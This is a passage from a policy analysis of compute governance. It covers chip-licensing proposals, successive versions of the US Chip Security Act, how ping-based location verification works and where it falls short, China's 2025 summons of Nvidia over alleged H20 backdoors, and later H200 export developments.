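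The fear of concealment depends heavily on how a chip requests its licence. In the firmware design, the owner sends an ID number and receives a short file, and can read both. In the later design, the chip generates about 10 kilobytes of fresh random numbers for each renewal so that nobody can reuse an old licence. Random numbers look exactly like encrypted data, so an owner could not tell whether a malicious chip was leaking secrets in its renewal requests, each of which has room for some 300 encryption keys. Petrie acknowledges that this may worry people who run disconnected data centres, and also describes circuits that use a simple counter. An owner could predict the counter's output, which makes it the better choice where trust is low.

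Overreach is the most serious of the four fears about licensing. CNAS would use licences against smugglers and against owners who refused to take part in legally required verification. Foster sees each renewal as a chance to make companies report what they are doing with their chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and describes licensing as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use to halt large-scale AI development. Some of these uses may be justified, but a buyer who accepts a licence to prevent smuggling has to expect pressure to use it for other things.

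The CNAS security module would add to this power by also blocking chips with out-of-date firmware. CNAS intends this to make owners fix security holes, but owners could then no longer refuse an update without losing the use of their chips. A licence can stay narrow only if owners can renew it without accepting firmware changes.

CNAS would put the module in all high-performance data-centre chips but require a licence only "where applicable". Foster said of Google in the United States that "you can kind of trust that they'll keep things under control", and suggested looking more carefully at companies in places such as Malaysia. American and foreign companies could therefore own identical chips under very different conditions.

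### Foster's planned licensing bill

In May 2025, Foster was planning a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Reuters noted that licensing would be technically harder than tracking. The bill he and his colleagues introduced that month called only for a study of licensing. On 12 November 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year, Newsroom America reported. This would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect.

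The new bill could create a much stricter system than the one Foster described in his 2025 talk. In Foster's system, owners would renew their licences about every six months, and a chip would check its licence against a trusted internal timer whenever it started. Half of a staggered fleet would still have valid licences 90 days after a cut-off, and a chip that was already running could presumably continue until its next restart. If the bill made chips contact the issuer before every connection, owners would lose most of the time they would otherwise have before their chips stopped working, and a failure at the issuer could affect them the same day.

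## The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up in countries such as China. This requirement is much weaker than a licensing scheme, because a chip that failed the check would keep working. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the bill in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, including Foster. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

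Lawmakers rewrote the bill several times. The May 2025 version could have led to chips that their owners did not fully control, whereas a company could comply with later versions by letting an inspector count its chips. Anyone who claims that the bill creates a backdoor therefore needs to say which version they mean.

### How the text changed

The table compares the four House versions. In each, the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules, and the deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law.

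| Version | What exported chips would need | Deadline | What companies would report | What could come later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | A mechanism that verifies location | 180 days | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or has suffered tampering | Any further mechanism the department judged appropriate after a one-year study; it would have to require these |
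| July 2025, draft | Location verification by audit, company certification, ping or another reliable method | One year | The same three things | Enhanced mechanisms, with incentives for companies to adopt them |
| March 2026, House committee | A mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | One year | Every failure to confirm that a chip has not gone astray | Enhanced mechanisms, which the department could require up to about four years after enactment |
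| June 2026, defence bill amendment | The same, as far as the department's own report recommends it | Report in 210 days, proposed rule in 270, final rule in one year | The same failures, if the department chooses to ask for them | The same as in March |

The original text, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act*, had a narrow first requirement and a very broad second stage. Within 180 days, exported chips would need location verification, using techniques that were already feasible. Commerce would then study additional mechanisms, including "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how a chip works if someone had acquired it illicitly. This was the closest the bill came to Foster's idea of chips that would not start without a licence. A new mechanism could serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the commerce secretary considered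 appropriate. If the secretary found a suitable one, the department would have to require it within two years.

A revised draft followed on 15 July 2025, the same month that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20. This version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), no longer said that chips had to be "outfitted with" a mechanism, only "secured by" one, and it gave examples of what would count:

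- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips were supposed to be;
- periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that all its chips were accounted for;
- ping-based location verification, which limits how far away a chip can be by timing its signed reply to a server at a known place;
- any other method that could establish a chip's location with significant confidence.

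The first two need no new code in the chip at all. They do favour American companies, though. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could vouch for its own chips if Commerce was satisfied that it kept them under secure control. A Malaysian company with identical chips next door could not, so it was more likely to face inspectors or pings. The June 2026 amendment narrowed this gap by letting Commerce accept certifications from other organisations it considered reliable. (The amendment calls the certifications "attestations", but a company makes them, and no chip signs anything.)

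Earlier versions of the bill treated a chip as out of place if it was anywhere other than the location in its export licence. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, instead required checks to establish whether a chip had gone illegally to a destination of concern. The June amendment defines these destinations as countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any other country that Commerce adds.

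The committee also changed what triggers a report. The 2025 wording required a company to report only if it obtained credible information that something was wrong, whereas the March 2026 wording required a report when a check failed to show that everything was all right. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips abroad, and 0.5% of them miss a monthly check because of repairs or network trouble. The company would probably have nothing to report under the 2025 wording. Under the March wording, it would have to explain 500 chips and tell the Bureau of Industry and Security about any it couldn't account for within a reasonable time. This is much better for catching smugglers, since a smuggled chip is more likely to stop responding than to transmit a location in Shenzhen. But an honest owner who disconnects a data centre would also start to look suspicious.

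Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the congressman submitted for the House defence bill on 28 June, weakened this rule. The committee's text had called for a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement, and the amendment changed this to "may include". Under the amendment, Commerce would first write a report recommending mechanisms, and the requirement would apply only to the extent that it was consistent with that report. The secretary could also waive the whole scheme, with 30 days' notice to Congress, after finding that it unduly burdened American competitiveness, that it was inconsistent with national security and that other export powers had not solved the problem of competing foreign chips.

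By contrast, the amendment expanded the bill's record-keeping provisions. Every version from May 2025 onwards would let Commerce keep a register of exported chips, with the location and current user of each. At first, only companies with export authorisations would have had to supply the information. By June 2026, the bill would let the department demand it from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. A foreign government worried about surveillance probably has more reason to worry about this register than about the pings, because the register could show the US government roughly how much advanced computing power each foreign company had and where.

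The June amendment drops workload verification and the alteration of illicitly acquired chips from the list of mechanisms for further study. It also removes the broad foreign-policy purpose. Commerce would examine ways to prevent tampering and "any other method" for preventing unauthorised use, and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat each method on a large scale. The first assessment would come two years after enactment, with annual updates for three years.

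### The clause on kill switches

The May 2025 text did not mention kill switches. The July draft added a clause about them, and the June 2026 amendment has a very similar one. Under this clause, nothing in the law should be read as directing the secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means making a chip stop working, or work less well, outside an approved area, whereas location verification would only tell someone that the chip had left.

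The clause is weaker than a ban. It prevents anyone from reading the law as an order to require kill switches, but it does not forbid the secretary from requiring them. Elsewhere, the amendment lets the secretary require enhanced mechanisms that the department judges appropriate, and it leaves the department's other powers under export law unchanged. A company fighting such a requirement in court could use the clause as good evidence of what Congress intended. Still, a sentence beginning "The Secretary may not require" would reassure foreign buyers more, and supporters would lose nothing by adding it if they have no plans for kill switches.

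The same clause's wording on cybersecurity became looser. In July 2025 it referred to mechanisms that "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, but by June 2026 the wording was "meaningfully undermine", which leaves room for features that add some risk. The amendment also clarifies that the law does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. A ping-based check would therefore most likely arrive as software or firmware, through the update channel that Nvidia already controls.

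### From committee to the defence bill

The committee voted 42–0 to advance the bill on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had given the bill new urgency.

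Supporters then looked for a faster route than a separate vote in each chamber. In July, the Senate's managers planned to add the act and two other chip bills to their package of changes to the Senate defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks reposted. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act would push US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The news item described the Chip Security Act's part of the package only as a requirement for businesses to track their AI chips abroad. The November draft of the act offered a choice of facility inspections, company statements or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

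*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) reported that the chip bills regained momentum in November because of a scandal at Nvidia, where Huang resigned over an affair that raised national security concerns and returned 11 days later. On 3 December, Tim Scott gave the last approval the measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congressional leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and expected to release the combined text within days.

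The act was therefore close to becoming law in early December, but nobody outside the negotiations could yet read the final wording. Small changes could matter a lot, such as whether companies "shall" or "may" report failed checks. If the final law kept the June timetable and the president signed it on 20 December 2026, Commerce's report would be due in mid-July 2027, its proposed rule in mid-September and the final rule in December. Enhanced mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

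The Act would also affect Chinese buyers. The US government still allows case-by-case sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The House texts cover chips exported to any foreign country, so even a chip sold legally to a Chinese company would need some approved mechanism. Most of the checks, however, would apply to buyers in places such as Malaysia or the Gulf, where the worry is that chips will be resold.

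### How ping-based location works

A ping is a short message that asks a computer for an immediate reply. Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It would work roughly like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, picks a fresh random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends the result back.
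3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which confirms that the reply came from a holder of that chip's key.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time. If this rules out a forbidden destination, the chip passes.

The random number stops the owner from preparing a reply in advance and leaving it on a machine near the server. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes T milliseconds, the chip can be at most

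200 × T ÷ 2 = 100 × T kilometres

from the server. A reply in 3 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 300 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai could not answer a server in Singapore by fibre in less than 38 milliseconds, however good its connection.

Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. They can come from slow equipment, busy networks, indirect cables or an owner who deliberately holds back the reply. For example, a chip in Penang, about 600 kilometres from a server in Singapore, might have a 900-kilometre cable route and lose another millisecond to equipment. Its reply would take 10 milliseconds. This would show only that the chip was within 1,000 kilometres of the server, which is imprecise but enough to rule out Shanghai.

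The method works less well near a border. A 300-kilometre circle around Hanoi includes part of southern China, so a server there would have to require replies within about one millisecond, which is difficult unless the chips are in or near the same city. Adding servers helps, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, about 50% faster than light in fibre. A smuggler with a private radio link could in theory answer a server 450 kilometres away in 3 milliseconds, or answer a server in Singapore from Shanghai in about 25. A cautious operator would therefore use 150 × T instead of 100 × T.

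### What the server learns

A successful ping gives the server a record of which chip key responded, when, and the farthest away the chip could have been. The server usually also receives a network address. Over months, these records could show when a data centre expanded or had a long outage. Pings don't give coordinates as GPS does. Nvidia's optional location software doesn't rely on GPS either, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

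The exchange need not reveal anything about the customer's data, AI model or workload. It also does not let the server slow the chip down, switch it off or change its firmware. Any such power would come from the ordinary update channel, which exists with or without pings. But a firmware author could add other commands to the same function, so an owner has to know what the code does as well as what the law requires.

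The method also has important limits for enforcers. A smuggled chip would fail the check, but so would one that is broken, switched off or behind a faulty network connection. The check does not identify who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet without causing a failure. Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can also load it onto a machine beside the server, which would pass the check wherever the chip itself is sent. Merely relaying the server's request to a distant chip would not work, because the relay takes time.

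A ping can therefore alert enforcers, but it can't stop a smuggler from disconnecting a chip and continuing to use it. Enforcers could question the buyer, refuse further sales or send an inspector, but all of these work better against a company that wants more chips than against one that has disappeared. Some supporters of tougher rules will see the ping's inability to disable a chip as a reason to add a kill switch, but for a foreign buyer, that limit is the main thing that makes the feature tolerable.

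### Industry objections and supporters' replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. The association and allied trade groups also objected that the mechanisms could make chips less secure and damage customers' trust in American products. The bill's supporters, in Congress and outside it, include people worried mainly about China and people worried mainly about AI. Advocacy groups backing it include FDD Action and CAIS Action.

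The objection that the mechanisms are untested is strong against pings but weak against the bill as a whole. Companies have long audited warehouses and certified inventories. Timing a network reply isn't new either, but nobody has shown that it would work across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might gain millions of dollars by cheating. The bill covers only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. This partly answers the objection, but a technique that is feasible to install can still be easy to defeat.

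Foster says Nvidia privately called the safeguards feasible, but this is one politician's recollection, he is a cosponsor of the bill, and he says the company never put anything in writing. Other evidence also suggests the safeguards are feasible. In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products, and independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Nvidia also announced its own optional location software three months before its trade association described tracking as potentially infeasible.

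Foster and the association could both be partly right. Nvidia may be able to add a location check easily even if smaller companies would struggle to, or if nobody knows how to make the check resist a determined owner. But it is hard to defend calling the bill's requirements "infeasible", particularly since the bill accepts audits. The association would have a better case if it argued that the checks might burden honest customers more than they burden smugglers.

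The security risks depend largely on which method Commerce chooses. An audit opens no new way into a chip over the internet, but an inspector inside the building might learn more about the customer's business than a ping would reveal. A ping needs a function that answers outside messages, and any such function can have bugs. The government's register would be a more attractive target than any one chip's key, since a single theft could reveal where a large share of the world's AI chips are. None of the House versions specifies how Commerce would protect the register, although the later ones require the department to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers enhanced mechanisms.

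Supporters respond to distrust mainly by arguing that verification could lead to more exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the chairman, Brian Mast, as saying that the United States needs confidence that exported chips won't end up with the Chinese military. Before the committee vote, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) presented the bill as a bipartisan measure against smuggling. Early versions of the bill expressed hope that better checks would allow "streamlined and larger shipments" for international partners. A country that currently has trouble getting chips might well accept verification in exchange for larger shipments, since the checks require only a few milliseconds of signed network traffic.

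The bill would make the checks compulsory, though, without guaranteeing looser export controls in return. The June amendment only calls for Commerce to include "any recommendations" for relaxing the controls in its reports to Congress, so a buyer in the Gulf could accept the checks and receive no extra chips. Supporters who want to persuade foreign customers that the bill is good for them could add a specific benefit, such as a deadline for approving sales to buyers whose chips pass.

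Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. A smuggler might also borrow chips to replace missing ones. Rehman argues that the deadlines are too long given how fast AI is advancing, and assumes that pressure from the chip industry extended them.

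Rehman also wants the register to be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty on AI. As the bill stands, the register would be of limited use for that, because a treaty would need records that both sides could check. The register covers chips in foreign countries, so Washington would learn a good deal about its rivals' American-made chips, but those rivals would learn nothing about chips in the United States.

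### The backdoor charge, version by version

The first requirement of the May 2025 bill would rarely have come close to being a backdoor in the strict sense. It concerned only the chip's location, and future buyers would have known about it before they paid. But it also covered "in-country" transfers, in which a chip gets a new user within the same foreign country. A company that had bought an ordinary chip before the law took effect might have had to add location verification before selling the chip to someone else in that country. Such a company would have had much better grounds than a future buyer for calling the feature a backdoor.

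The second stage of the May bill deserved more suspicion. If Commerce had required a way to change how illicitly acquired chips worked, someone would have needed the power to decide that a chip was illicit and then alter it remotely or in advance. That would effectively have been a kill switch, and an owner who disputed the decision could have lost the use of the chip during the dispute. The bill ordered a study of such methods rather than requiring one, but it would have obliged the department to adopt any it judged appropriate, so people who feared such a feature in the summer of 2025 had a basis for their fear in the bill itself.

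"Backdoor" is the wrong word for the main requirement in the July 2025 draft and later versions. An audit or a certification involves no access to the chip. A ping is a declared function that reports location, and it becomes a backdoor only if its code does more than that or if a government forces it onto chips whose owners never agreed to it. Buyers would have less choice than the list of methods suggests, because Commerce would decide which methods to accept. The June amendment lets the department set different requirements for different regions and companies. A buyer in one country might need only an annual inventory, while a competitor elsewhere had to install new firmware.

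The June amendment states that nothing in the section directs the secretary to apply its requirements to chips in the United States. A foreign government can therefore object to the act as unequal treatment without claiming that it contains a backdoor.

None of the House texts does much about concealment. They don't require designers to show foreign buyers the firmware that answers pings, or to let them confirm that their chips run it. The texts would be fairly easy to improve. The owner could record every message, and the designer could use a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each random number, which would leave the chip no room to hide other data in its reply. An owner could then be confident that the ping leaked nothing, though not that the rest of the chip was free of backdoors.

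## China's summons of Nvidia over the H20

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed for Chinese customers. The regulator based its case partly on the fact that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act had been introduced less than three months earlier and had made no progress in Congress, but it was already causing trouble for Nvidia in China.

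### The months before the summons

The H20 is a version of the H200 that Nvidia weakened to stay within American export limits. Chinese companies had been buying it since late 2023 (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*). The Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced the change during a visit to Beijing, and the company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Nvidia's revenue from China was $17 billion, or 13% of its total, in the financial year that ended in January 2025, Reuters reported.

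The reversal was unpopular in both countries. Leading Democratic senators complained that the H20 would give China capabilities that its own chips could not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales, saying that the chip was not advanced and that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. These remarks made many people in China more sceptical of the H20, and the Chinese commerce ministry denied having asked for it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

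Chinese officials began warning about backdoors before the summons. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, wrote on social media that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors. It said manufacturers could use them to turn on a microphone or collect data by sending a particular signal. The ministry suggested that people in the most sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

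The White House's AI Action Plan, published a few days later, recommended that officials explore "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced AI chips out of "countries of concern". A suspicious reader in Beijing could take the word "existing" as an admission that chips already on sale could report their location.

### What the regulator alleged

Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the regulator's statement in full. It is only a few sentences long and contains three factual claims:

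- Recent disclosures had shown that Nvidia's computing chips had serious security problems.
- US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in advanced chips exported from the United States.
- American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature.

The regulator cited China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law. It told Nvidia to explain the risks that "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 posed to Chinese users, and to submit supporting documents. It did not name the lawmakers or the experts.

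The second claim was true, and the regulator could have proved it by citing the bill. The third is harder to assess because a company can have a mature technology without installing it in a particular product. Some news reports blurred this distinction. Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) reported that the regulator had said the technologies were built into the H20. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the state news agency's English account, kept close to the original wording.

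The phrase "vulnerabilities and backdoors" also combined accidental flaws with deliberate ones. Nearly every complex chip has some accidental flaws, so Nvidia could not truthfully deny the whole charge. That evening, a spokesperson denied the more serious half, telling the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

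A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Each of the three laws lets officials summon a company after finding a significant risk, and the company must then fix the problem. Geopolitechs put the largest likely fine for Nvidia at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is trivial for a company of its size.

The greater threat was a formal cybersecurity review. In March 2023 the CAC opened one into the American memory chip maker Micron, and within two months it ruled that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese buyers became wary of them. The CAC did not open such a review when it summoned Nvidia, but Nvidia's customers knew what had happened to Micron's customers.

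### What American experts had said

The unnamed experts may be among the independent specialists who, along with Foster, told Reuters in May that Nvidia's products already contained much of the tracking technology. Reuters also reported that Google tracked the location of AI chips across its data centres for security. Tim Fist, a former engineer who was director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said that timing a chip's replies would give only a general, country-level location.

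These statements roughly support what the regulator said about tracking, but they fall well short of showing that the H20 was secretly reporting its position. A chip that can sign a message has the main capability needed for a location check, but someone still has to write the code that responds to the server, and the chip's owner has to let the messages through.

The public evidence for "remote shutdown" was much weaker. Foster and CNAS had both described licensing as something companies could build in future. If these were the regulator's sources, it was wrong to call the technology mature. It may have had others, but it did not disclose any.

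State media repeated the allegation in stronger terms. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said Nvidia could achieve "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Sun Malaysia. The Communist Party newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company. Neither the CAC nor these outlets are known to have published evidence that outsiders could check, such as a suspicious circuit, a piece of code or a recording of unexplained network traffic.

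A lack of published evidence doesn't prove that the H20 has no backdoor. Swiss investigators examined a Crypto AG machine and could neither prove nor refute tampering, although the accusation was true. But the Chinese government was better placed than most buyers to look for a backdoor. Chinese companies had owned H20s for well over a year, so government laboratories could have bought some, opened them and monitored their communications. The government also had reason to publish a discovery, which would have embarrassed Washington and helped Huawei. The regulator might still have kept a discovery secret to avoid revealing its methods, so its silence is only moderate evidence that it had found nothing.

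Some readers who commented on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) wondered how a shutdown command would reach a chip inside a data centre that blocked outside connections. This is a good objection to the idea that an American official could turn off Chinese chips remotely. It is weaker against a hidden timer, or a trigger hidden in data the owner loads, because neither needs an outside connection. Such a feature would be hard to aim at one country unless Nvidia put it only in a model made for that country. The H20 is such a model, so China has slightly more reason to worry about it than about a chip that American companies also use.

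### Nvidia's reply

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, answered critics in Washington and Beijing at greater length in a post on Nvidia's blog in early August. He argued that American policymakers should not require kill switches, and assured other readers that Nvidia's chips do not contain them.

The post's main argument is that a kill switch in a chip would be a permanent flaw that the user could not remove. Some people had pointed to phones, whose owners can locate or erase them remotely, as a model for AI chips. Reber replied that those phone features are optional software that the user controls. The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides that the customer shouldn't be driving.

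The comparison fits a licensing scheme well, since the issuer could stop a chip that the customer had paid for, but it doesn't fit a simple location check. A dealer who can see which country a car is in has some power over the driver, especially if the dealer reports to the police, but can't apply the brake. Reber's emphasis on permanence applies mainly to features built into the circuits. Nvidia could repair a bad firmware feature with an update, though the customer would depend on Nvidia to supply it.

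Nvidia says very little about location in the post. Apart from the reference to phones, it discusses ways to disable or enter a chip, while the CAC had complained about tracking as well as shutdown. Nvidia's "no spyware" statement would rule out a chip that secretly reported its position, but not a location check built later from functions the chip already had. Within months, Nvidia announced optional software with such a check.

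Reber lists many uses of Nvidia's processors, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines, to show how much damage a bad rule could do. But the Chip Security Act concerns advanced AI chips, which are rarely used in casino machines. The list would be more relevant to a rule requiring a kill switch in every graphics processor.

Reber's account of the history is also questionable. Reber claims that until recently everyone agreed that companies should fix vulnerabilities and not create them, but the same post describes the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993. Governments have disagreed about this for decades, which makes Reber's warning more relevant but undermines the idea that Washington is abandoning a settled principle.

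According to the post, Clipper had flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. The flaw Blaze found let users avoid wiretaps on their own calls. The closest equivalent for AI chips would be an owner fooling a location check, which would make the check less useful to enforcers without exposing other customers to attack.

Foreign users of Clipper had to trust the American agencies that held its keys, and a Chinese company would similarly have to trust Nvidia or the Commerce Department if either ran the location server. The harm would usually be much smaller, though, because a location check need reveal only roughly where a chip is, while Clipper's keys could reveal what people said on the phone.

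The Clipper comparison is a reasonable argument against giving one government a master key to private data, but it is weak against location checks in general. Reber could have made a better case by asking who would run the server, how long it would keep the records and whether a customer could refuse to answer. Nvidia's position would then have been harder to dismiss as a defence of its sales.

Reber recommends "independent validation" as part of good security. This was the most promising part of the post for a Chinese regulator, but the post doesn't offer the CAC any source code, design files or help with testing chips. Nvidia may have supplied some of these privately, since the CAC had asked for supporting materials.

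### Trackers in server shipments

On 13 August 2025, two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they considered likely to reach China illegally. According to the Reuters text in The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), two people with direct knowledge of the practice said that agents used the trackers only on selected shipments under investigation.

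The agents hid trackers in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. According to Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, the shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. Fortune (2025) noted that American police have used trackers in this way for decades and wanted them here to build cases against smugglers.

A tracker of this kind is separate from the chip. It can show that a box went from Malaysia to Shenzhen, but it doesn't use the chip's signing key, run in its firmware or reveal what the chip computes. Anyone who finds it can remove it without harming the server. It also covers only one shipment, and it stops being useful if the smuggler unpacks the servers and throws the packaging away. A location function in the chip would cover every chip of that model for years, and the owner might be unable to remove it.

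The trackers support one part of China's suspicion, because they show that American authorities were willing to hide devices in commercial hardware without telling the recipient. A person who can open a server to insert a tracker could also insert something more harmful. But this risk arises during delivery, and it would exist even if Nvidia's chips had no backdoors. A buyer could reduce it by inspecting servers on arrival, which is far easier than searching a chip for a hidden circuit.

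The story is also weak evidence against the idea that Nvidia's chips were already reporting their locations to Washington. Agents who could get locations from the chips would have had less reason to hide trackers in boxes, though they might still have used trackers to get evidence they could show in court without exposing a secret source.

Jessica Durdu, a commentator for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, argued against the Chip Security Act in *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, writing that the trackers showed how officials could enforce export rules without putting surveillance into the chip itself. Durdu thereby accepted that some enforcement was legitimate, a notable concession from a critic of American policy. But trackers are hard to use at scale, because investigators need to suspect a shipment before they can track it, and Fist had told Reuters that the Bureau of Industry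 and Security had no idea which exported chips to investigate first.

### What Chinese companies could buy afterwards

Chen expected H20 sales to stay strong, particularly to large Chinese technology companies. But by 12 August the authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging them from using the chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices discouraged this most strongly for government and national security work. Durdu reported that officials had also called in ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu to explain why they relied on the H20. Tencent said it had enough chips and no plans to buy H20s, according to a digest of the Chinese press in ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025).

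In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, and to cancel their orders. The summons had not mentioned that chip.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which the CFR, an American think tank, describes as far more powerful than any other AI chip that US firms sell there. The US government began to consider applications individually in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States and incur a 25% tariff before going on to China. This detour would also give American agents a chance to open the shipments, although nobody has reported that they did.

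This time Beijing was the main obstacle. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in May 2026 that the company had yet to earn any revenue from the H200 in China and didn't know whether China would allow any imports. In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) noted that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors.

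Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that month that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first significant deliveries came in August under individual Chinese import licences. Washington had allowed each approved company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

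By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

Nvidia later disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be $4,000 for each chip in the reported stockpile, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as Chinese sales, or the anonymous sources' figure was too high.

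On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) linked the announcement to growing American scrutiny after Huang's resignation. The halt therefore isn't proof of Chinese distrust.

### Security, bargaining or industrial policy

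Observers have offered three main explanations for China's conduct: the regulator may have feared that the chips had backdoors, the government may have wanted leverage in trade talks, or it may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. These motives can coexist, but they lead to different predictions.

| Motive | What Beijing would probably do | What would be surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Security concern | Test the chips, restrict government and military use most, and relax only after an inspection or a fix | Sensitive institutions buying similar chips; approvals without technical conditions |
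| Trade bargaining | Apply pressure around negotiations and ease it after an American concession | Continued resistance after a large concession |
| Support for domestic chipmakers | Ration imports according to domestic shortages and favour buyers who can't use a Chinese chip | Unlimited imports of chips that compete with Huawei's |

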